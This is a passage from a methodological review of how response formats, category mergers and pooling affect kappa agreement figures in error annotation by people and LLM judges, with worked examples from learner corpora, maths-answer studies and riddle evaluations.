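Warrens then proves that for a table with three or more categories, there is always a merger of categories that raises kappa and another that lowers it. This holds if at least two of the cells for disagreements are non-zero and have different values.

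That condition is slightly too weak. Suppose two raters use three types for 50%, 30% and 20% of outputs, and confuse every pair half as often as chance predicts. The disagreement cells then hold 7.5%, 5% and 3% of outputs, which satisfies the condition, yet kappa is 0.5 before and after any merger. *On Agreement Tables with Constant Kappa Values* identifies a class of tables in which merging leaves kappa unchanged. The theorem holds only if the raters confuse some pairs more than others, relative to chance, as real raters almost always do.

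The fixed-accuracy model with equally common categories is one of the exceptions, which helps to explain its prediction about longer lists. If raters are 90% accurate on 14 categories and their labels are then merged into two groups of seven, kappa stays at 0.80. Raters who are 90% accurate on a two-way choice get only 0.64. The difference arises because mistakes within a group no longer count after merging, which makes the first raters about 95% accurate on the two groups. Merging existing labels is therefore a poor way to estimate the kappa that raters would get from a shorter list, unless their accuracy on the shorter list improves in the same way.

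Repeatedly merging categories can change kappa substantially. Warrens uses a table of occupational status for 3,500 British father-son pairs, with five categories and a kappa of 0.182. Merging categories one step at a time until two remain can raise kappa to 0.406 or lower it to −0.282, depending on which categories are merged. *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* extends the theorem to more than two raters.

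This matters when researchers revise a taxonomy until it reaches a target. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), four LLMs label five agent runs in each round, and the target is a mean Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75. If the mean falls short, the procedure merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. Merging categories that the raters can't tell apart is often sensible, but the theorem implies that there is nearly always a merger that would raise kappa on the labels already collected, whether or not the distinction was worth keeping. Stopping at the first success also tends to select rounds in which kappa was high by chance, and this effect could be large with only five runs per round.

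Warrens doubts that statistical criteria alone are a sound basis for merging categories, since the merged list may no longer make sense. Merging "invented a source" with "misquoted a source" might make a taxonomy more reliable but much less useful to someone trying to fix the model.

The effect of splitting categories is as hard to predict as the effect of merging them. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared taxonomies of software problems generated by two methods, TnT-LLM and CLIMB, at several levels of detail. For one set of problems, agreement on the TnT-LLM taxonomy fell from 0.469 at the broadest level to 0.372 at the finest, which had 69 categories in this example. Agreement on the CLIMB taxonomy stayed roughly stable and was 0.469 at the finest level. The paper links the fall to redundant and overly fine distinctions. Across taxonomies, agreement tended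 to be higher when categories were clearer and overlapped less, so what the new categories separate probably matters more than how many there are.

### Overall kappa as an average over categories

Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's Kappa is a Weighted Average*, gives a simpler reason why some mergers raise kappa and others lower it. The original kappa is the weighted average of the kappas from all the tables that can be made by merging one pair of categories, where each weight is that table's chance disagreement. Unless the merged kappas are all equal, some must be higher than the original and others lower. For the parents' table, the merged kappas are 0.31, 0.52 and 0.56, with weights of 0.26, 0.42 and 0.50, and their weighted average is 0.49.

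The same result holds if the researcher takes each category in turn and merges all the others into "anything else". This gives each category its own yes-or-no kappa, and overall kappa is the weighted average of these. Warrens gives the example of the religious affiliation of 2,574 people at age 16 and again in 2004, treating the two dates as two raters. Overall kappa is 0.668.

| Affiliation | Category kappa | Share of the weight |
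|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 0.707 | 42% |
| Catholic | 0.763 | 36% |
| Jewish | 0.861 | 4% |
| None or other | 0.357 | 18% |

It is hard to tell from overall kappa that one category is far less stable than the rest. The best category does little to raise it, because few people were in that category and its weight is small. Similarly, overall kappa would barely change whether raters agreed perfectly about a rare type of error or hardly at all, which is a serious drawback if the rare type is the dangerous one.

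In *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, Warrens (2014) accepts overall kappa as a rough summary because it always lies between the lowest and highest category kappas, but recommends reporting the category kappas separately when they differ.

Category kappas are also easier to interpret than the type term. In Case B, "no error" has a category kappa of 0.96, which is the detection kappa, and each of the five error types has 0.32. Their weighted average, with 36% of the weight on "no error", is the same 0.55. The 0.32 still slightly overstates how well the raters agree on error type, because when both label an output "no error", they also agree that it is not an arithmetic error, a misreading or any other type. Their kappa is 0.25 when only the outputs they both flagged are counted.

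### Pooling yes-or-no decisions

In multi-label annotation, each label has its own kappa. To get a single figure, some researchers calculate one kappa over all the decisions together, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) does for items with several tags. This pooled kappa can be higher than every separate kappa, because it is not an average of them.

Suppose two raters each mark the first of two error types on 90% of outputs and the second on 10%, choosing the outputs randomly and independently. For either type, observed agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Chance agreement is also 0.82, so kappa is 0.

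Pooling the decisions for both types leaves observed agreement at 0.82, but each rater says yes half of the time across the two types, so chance agreement drops to 0.50. Pooled kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. Two raters who detect errors with 90% accuracy when half of the outputs are wrong would have the same kappa, but the raters here have not looked at any outputs and share only a belief about which type is common.

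If the raters mark each type as often as one another, chance disagreement for the pooled decisions equals the average chance disagreement for the separate types plus twice the variance in prevalence across types. In the example, that is 0.18 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.50. The extra term makes pooled kappa higher than the weighted average of the separate kappas whenever some types are more common than others and the raters don't agree on everything.

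In real data, a pooled kappa can be noticeably higher than the weighted average of the kappas for each label. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges looked for six faults in how models had tested their own code, across 249 failed submissions. Fleiss' kappa for each fault ranged from 0.55 to 0.88, and prevalence ranged from 3% to 68%. The weighted average of the six kappas is about 0.68, while a single kappa over all the decisions would be about 0.80, which is higher than the kappa for five of the six faults. The weighted average for Zhou and colleagues' 17 codes is probably also lower than their pooled kappa of 0.472.

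Pooling has some merit because it gives raters credit for knowing which faults are common and which are rare, and a rater who had this backwards would be a bad one. But that knowledge doesn't help anyone decide which outputs have a given fault, which is usually what readers want the labels for.

Pooling decisions across labels also raises kappa when the list includes labels that no one uses. In a toy example from *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), three annotators look for 31 types of bias in four news sentences and use only 11 of the types. A single kappa pooled over those 11 types would be 0.27. Including the 20 unused types would raise it to 0.38, because the annotators are counted as agreeing 240 times that those types are absent.

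Menzner and Leidner avoid this by calculating chance agreement separately for each label and then averaging. The result is an average of the labels' own kappas, weighted by 2p(1 − p), where p is the label's prevalence. In their example it is 0.23, whether or not the unused types are included. In their simulations, annotators who ignored the items and labelled at fixed rates scored almost exactly zero by this method.

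The drawback is that a label on which raters never differ has no weight. Moons and Vandervieren point out that this applies both to a label that nobody marks and to one that every rater marks on every output, although agreement on the latter might seem to deserve some credit. Agreement that an error is absent can also matter. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers checking an aircraft against a list of possible defects, where most boxes should stay empty and a correctly empty box is useful information. Whether to count such agreement depends on whether the raters actually considered every item on the list.

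"Pooled kappa" is also the name of a method that averages observed agreement and chance agreement over the categories before calculating kappa. Moons and Vandervieren describe this method, which De Vries and colleagues published and which has been recommended to users of the coding program NVivo. For the two raters who mark at random, both averages are 0.82, so the method gives 0, while one kappa over all their decisions gives 0.64.

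## Experiments that change the response format

We can calculate how a response format affects agreement if raters' behaviour is fixed, but people and models may also answer differently when their options change. A forced choice can make raters name an error in a correct output, pick one label when several fit, or commit to an answer when they are unsure. Few experiments separate these effects, and most of the evidence on labels that don't fit comes from psychologists who study faces.

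### One answer where several would do

Researchers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how much this check depends on the response format. Under forced choice, a rater must label a comment either toxic or not toxic. In a response set, their alternative, the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable, so someone who could defend either verdict marks both.

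The experiments covered nine commercial LLMs and 11 rating tasks on properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. A judge chosen by its agreement with people's forced choices did up to 31% worse at filtering outputs or estimating how common a property was than a judge chosen using response sets.

In one example from Guerdan's notes to the study's code, forced choice ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives another example, from a task on the fluency of summaries. One forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the bias. The format didn't always matter, though. On a task about whether one sentence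 follows from another, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa also gave the least biased estimate.

The rankings can change because forced choice doesn't record which other answers a rater would have accepted. Suppose 30 of 100 people call a comment toxic and 70 call it not toxic. If 30% of those 70 would also have accepted "toxic", then 51 people find that label reasonable. A filter meant to remove comments that at least half of people find reasonable to call toxic should remove this one, but forced choice counts only 30 people, and asking more people the same question wouldn't correct the undercount.

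LLMs also differ in how they break such ties. When an LLM judge rated a summary "not fluent", the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across models. An LLM judge and a human rater can therefore both accept either answer and still disagree under forced choice.

The main weakness of these experiments is that no person answered in both formats. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about what else those people would have accepted. They based the range on the LLMs, which answered in both formats. The results show how far a ranking could change, but they don't measure the change with real human response sets. Most of the judges are also old models, so the rankings are of little use now.

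Kappa can also fall when two raters break ties differently. Suppose they both think that 35 of 100 outputs contain an error, 35 don't, and 30 could be labeled either way. With response sets, they would agree completely. Under forced choice, their kappa is 0.70 if each tosses a coin for the 30 ambiguous outputs, and 0.45 if one always says "error" and the other always says "no error". If both always say "no error", kappa is 1, and the data contain no sign that any output was ambiguous.

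For studies that already have forced-choice data, Guerdan's notes suggest collecting both forced-choice and response-set answers for about 100 items and using them to estimate what the other raters would have accepted. It is unclear whether response sets take more effort. The notes suggest that they may be easier than a forced choice between yes and no but slower when there are many options, so they would probably be slower for a list of 14 error types.

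### One error type or all of them

Raters who mark two error types usually mean that the output contains both errors, whereas marking a comment both "toxic" and "not toxic" means that it can be read either way. When an output contains two errors, making raters choose only one type loses information even if nothing is ambiguous.

In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently labelled 536 failed runs by teams of LLM agents on web tasks. They used four categories from Cemri and colleagues' longer list, marking every category that applied and also picking one as primary. The average run had 2.77 categories in the final labels, so keeping only one per run would discard almost two-thirds of the labels. In a study of LLM reasoning, about half of the failures also fitted several categories.

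| Decision | Agreement between pairs of annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Primary category | 89.9% | 0.62 |
| Exact set of categories | 64.7% | 0.57 |
| Broke a constraint of the task | 93.9% | 0.70 |
| Repeated itself or stalled | 79.2% | 0.37 |
| Left an error or other obstacle unresolved | 86.2% | 0.72 |
| Plan, action and outcome didn't match | 88.4% | 0.69 |

On these figures, requiring a single label raised kappa by only 0.05. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.55 to 0.69 for the primary category and 0.54 to 0.61 for the exact set).

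Exact-set agreement is a strict test. Four categories allow 15 non-empty combinations, and two annotators who differ on one category count as disagreeing just as much as two who share no category. If disagreements about the four categories were unrelated, pairs of annotators would match exactly on 57% of runs. They matched on 65%, so their disagreements tended to fall on the same runs. Kappa partly corrects for the strictness, because the annotators would choose the same set by chance only 17% of the time.

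The published coefficient of 0.62 for the primary category is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. With 89.9% agreement, a coefficient of 0.62 implies chance agreement of 73%, so annotators would have had to give about 85% of their primary labels to one category. Yet the most common primary category in the final labels covers only 38% of runs. A fourth annotator decided the final labels and could overrule the others, but kept at least one annotator's complete answer in 436 runs.

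The original labels therefore can't have been so lopsided. Even if the fourth annotator's changes account for as much of the difference as possible, chance agreement was at most about 55% and kappa was at least 0.77. If the original annotators used each category about as often as it appears in the final labels, kappa was about 0.86. Unless one of the other published figures is wrong, forcing annotators to choose one label raised kappa by 0.2 or 0.3, which is no longer a small increase.

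The comparison is also limited because the same annotators gave both answers, and thinking about every category may have affected which one they called primary. Giving the two formats to separate groups would be a cleaner test.

The low kappa for repetition and stalling seems to be at least partly due to annotators missing cases. They had to decide whether an agent that tried again was making a reasonable second attempt or repeating a plan that had already failed. The fourth annotator added 123 category labels that none of the others had given, 86 of them for this category. Judging from the agreement figures, the original annotators marked it on about 21% of runs, whereas the final labels include it on 54%. The fourth annotator may have applied the label too freely, but the others probably overlooked many cases. Forced choice would have hidden most of this, since repetition or stalling was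 the primary category in only 13% of runs.

Annotators agreed more often on location than on the full set of categories. All three picked exactly the same step as the earliest one worth correcting in 74% of runs, but chose the same set of categories in only 52%.

### A label where none fits

Psychologists have long argued about whether people everywhere recognise the same emotions in the same faces. Much of the evidence comes from forced choice, in which viewers see a photograph and pick the best word from a short list. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) describe a 1994 exchange in which Russell asked whether this format produced the agreement among viewers. Ekman replied that researchers had found comparable results when people matched faces to short stories or described the faces in their own words.

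A photograph intended to show anger illustrates Russell's concern. Most viewers called it contempt when choosing from one list, disgust when choosing from another, and frustration when choosing from a third. When the options included anger, frustration and other words, only 12.5% of viewers on average chose anger. A researcher who used only one list could have reported majority agreement on one label when another list would have produced a majority for a different label.

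One remedy is to let viewers reject the whole list. *The forced-choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions of emotion* (2001) describes experiments that added the option "none of these terms are correct". Viewers no longer agreed on wrong labels, and they chose "none" when they saw an unfamiliar expression. But agreement on which emotion particular expressions showed stayed above chance, and adding four more emotion words didn't change the pattern. Making viewers choose an emotion from the list had therefore produced some false agreement, but not all of the agreement.

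However, with six equally likely options, chance agreement is only about 17%, so agreement could have dropped substantially and still been reliably above chance.

*Emotion perception from a componential perspective* (Shuman, Clark-Polner and colleagues, 2015) gives a better idea of how often people choose "none of the above" when it is offered. In the first experiment, 61 people watched clips of actors expressing five emotions and chose from lists that included this option. Some lists described feelings, while others described what the actor might do next, what the actor thought of the situation or what message the actor was sending.

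Viewers chose the intended answer 62% of the time on average, well above chance, and "none of the above" 23% of the time. How often they chose "none" depended heavily on the options offered. They chose it for 1.7% of angry clips when the options were feelings, and for 61% of happy clips when the options were likely actions.

In a second experiment, 112 people chose from more general descriptions, such as "That is dangerous". They chose "none" only 8% of the time, but also chose the intended answer less often, 55% of the time. The remaining answers, which were wrong labels, rose from about 15% to about 37%. The experiments differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but viewers may have been more willing to pick a vaguer label without being better at picking the right one. Both experiments offered "none", so they don't show the effect of adding it.

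*The effect of forced choice on facial emotion recognition* compared forced choice with open labelling and rejected the concern that forced choice misrepresents how well people recognise emotions. This comparison is reassuring when the list has a good label for every face, but it is weaker evidence about faces without one, which is where the false agreement appeared.

*The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* summarises two reasons why critics think a list of options inflates accuracy. The list suggests answers that viewers might not have thought of, and it lets them guess by elimination. For example, viewers can easily choose amusement for someone who is cackling if the other options are anger, sadness and boredom. A list of error types could help raters in the same way, especially if most of the types are implausible for the output.

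In error annotation, the closest parallel to the unfamiliar expression is a failure that the taxonomy's designers never saw. Raters without an "other" option must give it some label, and if one sounds vaguely suitable, they may all choose it. A correct output is a more extreme case, because no error type can be right. Similarly, in research on faint facial expressions, a viewer who sees no expression must still name one if "neutral" isn't on the list, so the researcher can't distinguish failing to detect an expression from mistaking it for another.

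Forcing raters to find errors in correct outputs can raise or lower kappa. Suppose half of the outputs are correct and the other half each contain one of five equally common types of error. Two raters classify those errors with a kappa of 0.5. If they label the correct outputs at random, their kappa for the whole sample falls to 0.25. If they both label every correct output "unclear wording", one of the five types, it rises to 0.67, even though half of their labels describe errors that don't exist.

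A single "none of these" option would prevent this, but a rater who chose it could mean either that there is no error or that the list lacks the right type. Separate "no error" and "other error" options would distinguish detecting an error from classifying it. Neither approach helps when several labels fit. *Subjective and objective difficulty of emotional facial expression perception from dynamic stimuli* notes that people readily use several emotions to describe even textbook expressions, so a viewer who rejects "none" may still need more than one label.

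The effect is unlikely to be the same size in error annotation. Emotion researchers usually count how often viewers choose the intended emotion, which is closer to accuracy than to kappa. Most viewers also know what anger is, whereas annotators often have to learn a list of error types.

### No way to say "unsure"

There is much less evidence on what happens when raters can't say that they are unsure. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "Maybe" option to yes-or-no questions and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. A single choice then carries as much information as a response set. But that "Maybe" is for raters who understand the output and find it ambiguous. A rater who doesn't know when the Empire State Building opened can't tell whether the date in an output is right, even though the date itself isn't ambiguous. "Ambiguous" and "I can't tell" should arguably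 be separate answers.

Some studies give raters a default label to use when they are unsure. In *MultiSoc-4D*, by Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), four LLMs labelled Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. The models were instructed to answer "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when a comment was unclear. They relied heavily on these labels, answering "No" for sarcasm 96.4% of the time. On comments that all four labelled, Fleiss' kappa for sarcasm was −0.001.

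People labelled a sample of 500 comments with the same instructions. The table shows how many comments received each default label.

| Default label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: other | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |
| Sentiment: neutral | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Not hateful | 454 | 474 | 491 | 489 | 490 |
| Not sarcastic | 465 | 467 | 488 | 498 | 493 |

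The evidence does not fully support Pramanik and colleagues' conclusion that the instructions push LLMs in general towards default labels. Under the same instructions, Claude used "Other" and "Neutral" much less than people did. People also judged most comments not sarcastic, so a high rate of "No" partly reflects accurate labelling.

On average, the models failed to mark 75% of the comments that people found sarcastic and about 80% of those that people found hateful. The default rule may have contributed, or the models may have been poor at recognising sarcasm and hate in Bengali. The study didn't include a group of models without the rule, so its results can't separate these explanations.

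Kappa showed the problem for sarcasm, where the models all tended to say "No" but didn't agree on the exceptions. It was less useful as a warning for topic (0.41) and sentiment (0.56). Both values are moderate on Landis and Koch's scale, although three of the four models greatly overused the default labels on the sample that people checked. Kappa counts it as agreement when models fall back on "Other" for the same comments.

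The effect of a default rule depends on whether raters are unsure about the same outputs. Suppose 50 of 100 outputs contain an error. Each of two raters knows whether 80 of the outputs contain an error and is unsure about the other 20, 10 of which do.

| What raters do when unsure | Kappa if their doubts are unrelated | Kappa if they doubt the same outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Answer "no error" | 0.67 | 1.00 |
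| Answer "unsure" | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The default rule gives the highest kappa in the first column and ties for the highest in the second, even though each rater misses a fifth of the errors. When both raters doubt the same outputs, they miss the same ten errors and agree perfectly. With an "unsure" option, the researcher could see which outputs need checking. But kappa falls to 0.50 when the doubts are unrelated, because "unsure" from one rater and a verdict from the other count as a disagreement. Leaving out every output that either rater doubted would give a kappa of 1 in both cases, but would cover only 64 outputs on average if the doubts were unrelated, and 80 if they were shared.

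## Studies that measure detection and classification on the same outputs

Studies that report different kappas have usually used different raters, material, instructions and questions. A study in which the same raters detect and classify errors in the same outputs removes most of those differences, so it is the most direct test of whether raters find it harder to agree that there is an error or to agree on its type.

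The test has two weaknesses. A study can compare error types only for errors that both raters noticed, so the classification kappa usually covers fewer items than the detection kappa, and these are probably the more obvious errors. The detection and classification questions also have different numbers of possible answers, which changes kappa even if the raters' skill stays the same.

### Learner English, where errors are hard to notice

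Researchers who study language learners separated detection from classification years before anyone annotated LLM outputs. Dahlmeier, Ng and Wu (2013), in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of Learner English*, describe NUCLE, a collection of about 1,400 student essays in which English instructors marked the grammatical errors. In a pilot, three instructors marked 96 other essays, two working independently on each. They selected the faulty words, chose one of 27 error types and typed a correction. Dahlmeier and colleagues compared the markings word by word, using Cohen's kappa.

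| Instructors | Is this word part of an error? | What type of error is it? | Same type and same correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| A and C | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The kappas for whether a word is part of an error cover every word in the essays. The other kappas cover only words that both instructors marked, so no single kappa measures agreement on both detection and classification. All three pairs agreed less on whether a word was part of an error than on what the error was.

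Kappa can be low even for skilled raters when errors are rare, and the main collection had only about four errors per 100 words. But the instructors' agreement on errors was also low in plain percentages. If they marked between 4% and 10% of words, a kappa of 0.39 means when one instructor marked a word, the other marked it only 41% to 45% of the time. When both marked a word, they chose the same error type about 59% of the time, assuming the types were as common in the pilot as in the main collection.

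It is less clear whether the instructors were missing errors or marking correct words as errors. If 4% of words are wrong, kappa is 0.41 whether instructors find 60% of the errors and mark 1% of the correct words, or find 90% of the errors and mark 4% of the correct words.

Kappa is 0.55 for naming the type of a known error. Adding "no error" to the 27 types and calculating one kappa over every word would lower it to about 0.31. Including correct words lowers agreement a lot here, as in Case A.

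Agreement also depends on the size of the unit being judged. The instructors decided word by word where the errors were. In the main collection, 58% of sentences had no marked error, but the average essay had 33 marked errors. If the instructors had judged only whether each essay contained an error, they would almost always have said yes. They would have agreed nearly perfectly, but kappa would have been useless, as it is for detection on any sample that contains only failures.

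Even word-by-word comparison can count two instructors as disagreeing when they made the same correction. To correct "conduct survey", one might mark "conduct" and type "conduct a", while the other marks "survey" and types "a survey". Dahlmeier and colleagues trimmed the markings before comparing them to avoid this.

### Labelling corrections that already exist

In *Identifying Errors in a Learner Corpus* (2022), Dobrić argues that researchers should report agreement on the location of errors separately from agreement on their description, instead of combining the two as they commonly do. Dobrić reasons that annotators use a good deal of judgment at both stages. A combined figure can't show which stage needs better guidelines.

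The two stages are hard to separate completely, because the type of an error often depends on the correction the annotator has in mind. One NUCLE example is "The boy play soccer". Changing "play" to "plays" treats the mistake as an agreement error, and changing it to "played" treats it as a tense error. Changing "boy" to "boys" treats it as a noun error on a different word. Three annotators could therefore agree that the sentence is wrong and still record different errors.

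The SweLL project, which collected 502 essays by adult learners of Swedish, dealt with this by first producing a corrected version of each essay and then labelling the changes by type, as Volodina, Masciolini and colleagues (2025) describe in *SweLL with pride*. The *Correction annotation guidelines and codebook* from Språkbanken Text, a research unit at the University of Gothenburg, defines a correction as a difference between the learner's text and the corrected one. In slides published by Språkbanken Text, the project team argued that agreement on error codes is an objective measure only if the annotators work from the same corrected version.

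Volodina (2021) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 on 50 essays that two people labelled. Both figures cover only "annotated edges", which link words in the original to their corrections. An earlier step had already settled which words needed changing, so the edges are close to a failure-only sample. The figures don't show whether a second person would have corrected the same words.

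The gap between the two coefficients is odd, since they give almost identical values for unordered categories when every rater labels every item. The calculations may have differed in how they handled edges that had several labels or a label from only one annotator.

Even the lower figure is well above NUCLE's 0.55 for naming error types, although SweLL's list of types is slightly longer. Annotators who can see the correction have less to guess, which may explain part of the gap, but the projects also differed in language, annotators and error types.

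In *Error identification, correction and tagging* (Di Nuovo, De Paolis and colleagues, 2024), the same two annotators found, corrected and classified errors in 36 texts by learners of Italian. They chose from 120 error types, and their agreement on the type was moderate after the first round. It became almost perfect once they removed disagreements that were only apparent, such as those caused by distraction or formatting. Many disagreements about types may therefore be slips rather than differences of opinion. But the annotators had reviewed their own work by then, so the higher figure doesn't show how well two people would agree on new texts.

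Di Nuovo and colleagues also describe a study of learner Portuguese by del Río Gayo and Mendes, in which kappa was 0.86 with three broad error types and 0.85 with 37 narrower ones, though on different samples. Agreement varied much more with the kind of error, from 0.96 for spelling to 0.70 for word choice. This fits the earlier suggestion that the distinctions between categories affect agreement more than the number of categories does.

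### Maths answers, where errors are easy to notice

Beesetty's study measured both detection and classification on LLM outputs, with the opposite result to NUCLE's. Beesetty gave the name Compositional Collapse to the category in question, the noticed-and-dropped failure. For example, a model might identify that a rate changes partway through a problem and then fail to account for the change.

Twelve models worked on 22 problems, which were numerical variations on eight basic ones. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the twelve, was also the inspector. It read each question, reference answer and response, judged whether the model's answer was correct, and quoted any evidence of each type of failure.

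The native speakers, one per language, judged their 179 transcripts without seeing the inspector's verdicts or the name of the category. A second speaker per language then re-examined the 142 that the first had judged wrong. Beesetty also reran the inspector on those 142 with the same instructions as the speakers. The resulting kappas cover different sets of transcripts.

| Raters | Question | Transcripts covered | Kappa |
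|---|---|---|---|
| First speakers and inspector | Is the answer correct? | 178, both right and wrong | 0.93 |
| First speakers and inspector | Did the model notice and drop a detail? | 142 that the first speakers judged wrong | 0.09 |
| First and second speakers | Did the model notice and drop a detail? | 121 of the 142 | 0.66 |
| Second speakers and inspector | Did the model notice and drop a detail? | The same 121 | 0.09 |
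| Second speakers and inspector with the people's instructions | Did the model notice and drop a detail? | 106 of the 121 | 0.64 |
| Second speakers and inspector with its original instructions | Did the model notice and drop a detail? | The same 106 | 0.15 |

The 121 transcripts exclude those the second speakers called unclear. The 106 also exclude those the inspector called unclear when it had the people's instructions.

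The first speakers and the inspector disagreed about correctness on only four transcripts, all because of truncated text. In two of these, the speaker's copy was missing the final answer. They agreed on whether the model had noticed a detail and then dropped it in 72 of 142 transcripts, or 51%, compared with 46% expected by chance. PABAK and AC1, two alternatives to kappa, were both below 0.02.

The inspector found the failure in 94 transcripts and the first speakers found it in 52, but both found it in 38. Although the inspector was less strict overall, it didn't find the failure in 14 transcripts where the speakers did. If it had found the failure in all 52 of the speakers' transcripts and 42 others, kappa would have been 0.46.

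If the study had combined its two questions into one choice between "correct", "wrong, with this failure" and "wrong, without it", we estimate that kappa between the first speakers and the inspector would have risen from 0.09 to just under 0.4. Including correct answers therefore raises agreement here, as in Case B, whereas including correct words in NUCLE lowers it from 0.55 to about 0.31. The higher kappa in this study would still not help someone who wants to know why the models fail.

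Beesetty doesn't report how well two people agree on correctness, because the second speakers saw only answers that the first speakers had judged wrong. If two people agreed on correctness about as closely as the first speakers and the inspector did, including the correct answers would also raise kappa between people, but by much less, from 0.66 to about 0.76.

### How much of the disagreement came from the instructions

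The 0.09 is a poor guide to how hard the category is to apply. On the same 106 transcripts, the same inspector's agreement with the second speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64 when it had the instructions given to the people. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the model and the human labels stayed the same.

The two sets of instructions differed in at least four ways:

- The inspector's original definition included details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the people's covered only details it had noticed.
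- The inspector had to look for evidence of every type of failure in every transcript. People answered one question, and only about answers they had already judged wrong.
- People saw an example of the failure, and the inspector didn't.
- The inspector had to judge against the reference answer even when assessing the reasoning.

Beesetty changed all of these at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Asking a model to search for a fault may well make it more likely to find one. The reference answer clearly caused trouble on the two problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations had lost a detail. The inspector found the failure in 27 of 32 transcripts on those problems, the first speakers in four, and the second speakers in eight.

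These faulty translations explain only part of the disagreement. They came from a round of two problems that supplied 57 of the 142 transcripts. Without that round, the inspector found the failure 1.17 times as often as the first speakers, instead of 1.81 times, but their kappa was still only 0.18.

Other LLMs given the inspector's original instructions also agreed with the inspector much more on correctness than on the failure. Kappa with the inspector was 0.92 on correctness and 0.35 on the failure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 0.85 and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-32b. DeepSeek's kappa with either group of speakers was below 0.1, so agreement between two models would have been a misleading check on whether people would give the same labels.

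The kappa of 0.66 between people is a better guide to how reliable the category can be. It is still well below 0.93, which suggests that classification was the harder question here. But both groups of speakers had the same example, in which a model calculates a quantity and then leaves it out of the final step. They may have agreed partly because they looked for errors that closely resembled it. A different example might have produced a lower kappa, or the same kappa for a different set of transcripts.

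### What "unclear" does to the figure

The second speakers called 21 of the 142 transcripts unclear. Beesetty left these out of the main comparison and also tried counting them as "yes" or "no". Readers can use the published counts to calculate agreement with "unclear" as a third answer.

| How the 21 "unclear" answers count | Kappa between first and second speakers |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.66 |
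| As "no" | 0.65 |
| As "unclear" | 0.48 |
| As "yes" | 0.47 |

Counting these 21 answers as "no" barely changes kappa because the first speakers had answered "no" in 18 of those cases. The first speakers also had a "not sure" option but never used it in 179 judgments. Some may have answered "no" when in doubt, or the option may have been less prominent in their instructions. Beesetty notes that reformatting the first round's documents may also have removed some hesitation.

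The study therefore can't show whether the two groups would have been unsure about the same transcripts. It does show that the same two sets of labels can give a kappa of 0.66 for the clear cases and 0.48 for all cases. A reader also needs the number of unclear answers to know how often the category can be applied.

### One label for failures that fit several

Raters who see the same faults can still disagree if they have to choose one. Beesetty's inspector looked for three types of failure: the noticed-and-dropped failure, reasoning that starts out correct and later goes wrong ("drift"), and broken formatting. A fourth category covered all other failures. Because the inspector recorded evidence for each type separately, a failure could fit more than one type.

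In the full set of 2,316 graded responses, 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) fitted more than one type, and 761 of those 775 fitted both noticed-and-dropped and drift. This overlap is expected, since a model that drops a detail halfway through has usually reasoned correctly up to that point.

The original analysis gave each failure one label by checking the types in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. It checked for noticed-and-dropped details first, and that category was the most common failure for all twelve models. When Beesetty checked for drift first, drift became the most common failure for eleven of them. Across all six possible orders, the share of failures labeled noticed-and-dropped ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

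If two raters found identical evidence in every response but checked the failure types in opposite orders, they would name different types for about half of the failures. Their kappa would be around 0.29, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the definitions were unclear or that one rater had been careless.

If the two raters followed the same order instead, kappa would not show that the choice between the types was arbitrary. Beesetty recommends reporting how often categories overlap and trying other orders before comparing models.

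### Riddles with a reference answer

Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalRiddles*, asked native speakers to assess LLMs' answers to riddles about their own cultures. The speakers saw the riddle, a reference answer and the model's answer, and gave the model's answer a score from 0 to 3 and one of 13 response types, such as "hallucinated" or "right category, wrong entity". In 19 communities, defined by language and country, a second native speaker independently labelled some of the same answers, 4,018 in total.

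Cohen's kappa for whether an answer was correct was 0.80. It ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda, excluding two communities with too few correct answers. Some of this range is probably due to chance, because there were only about 210 answers per community on average. Models rarely solved the Luganda riddles, so the kappa of 1.00 may depend on agreement about a few correct answers.

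On the 13 types, kappa was 0.31, or 0.41 with partial credit when speakers chose different types with the same score. These figures cover the same 4,018 answers as the 0.80, including the correct ones, because four of the types describe correct answers. They therefore don't measure only how well people classify errors, since two speakers who disagree about whether an answer is correct cannot agree on its type.

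Still, most of the disagreement must have been about type. A kappa of 0.80 means the speakers disagreed about correctness on at most about 10% of answers, if they accepted answers at similar rates. They must have disagreed about type much more often than that, unless a single type covered nearly all answers.

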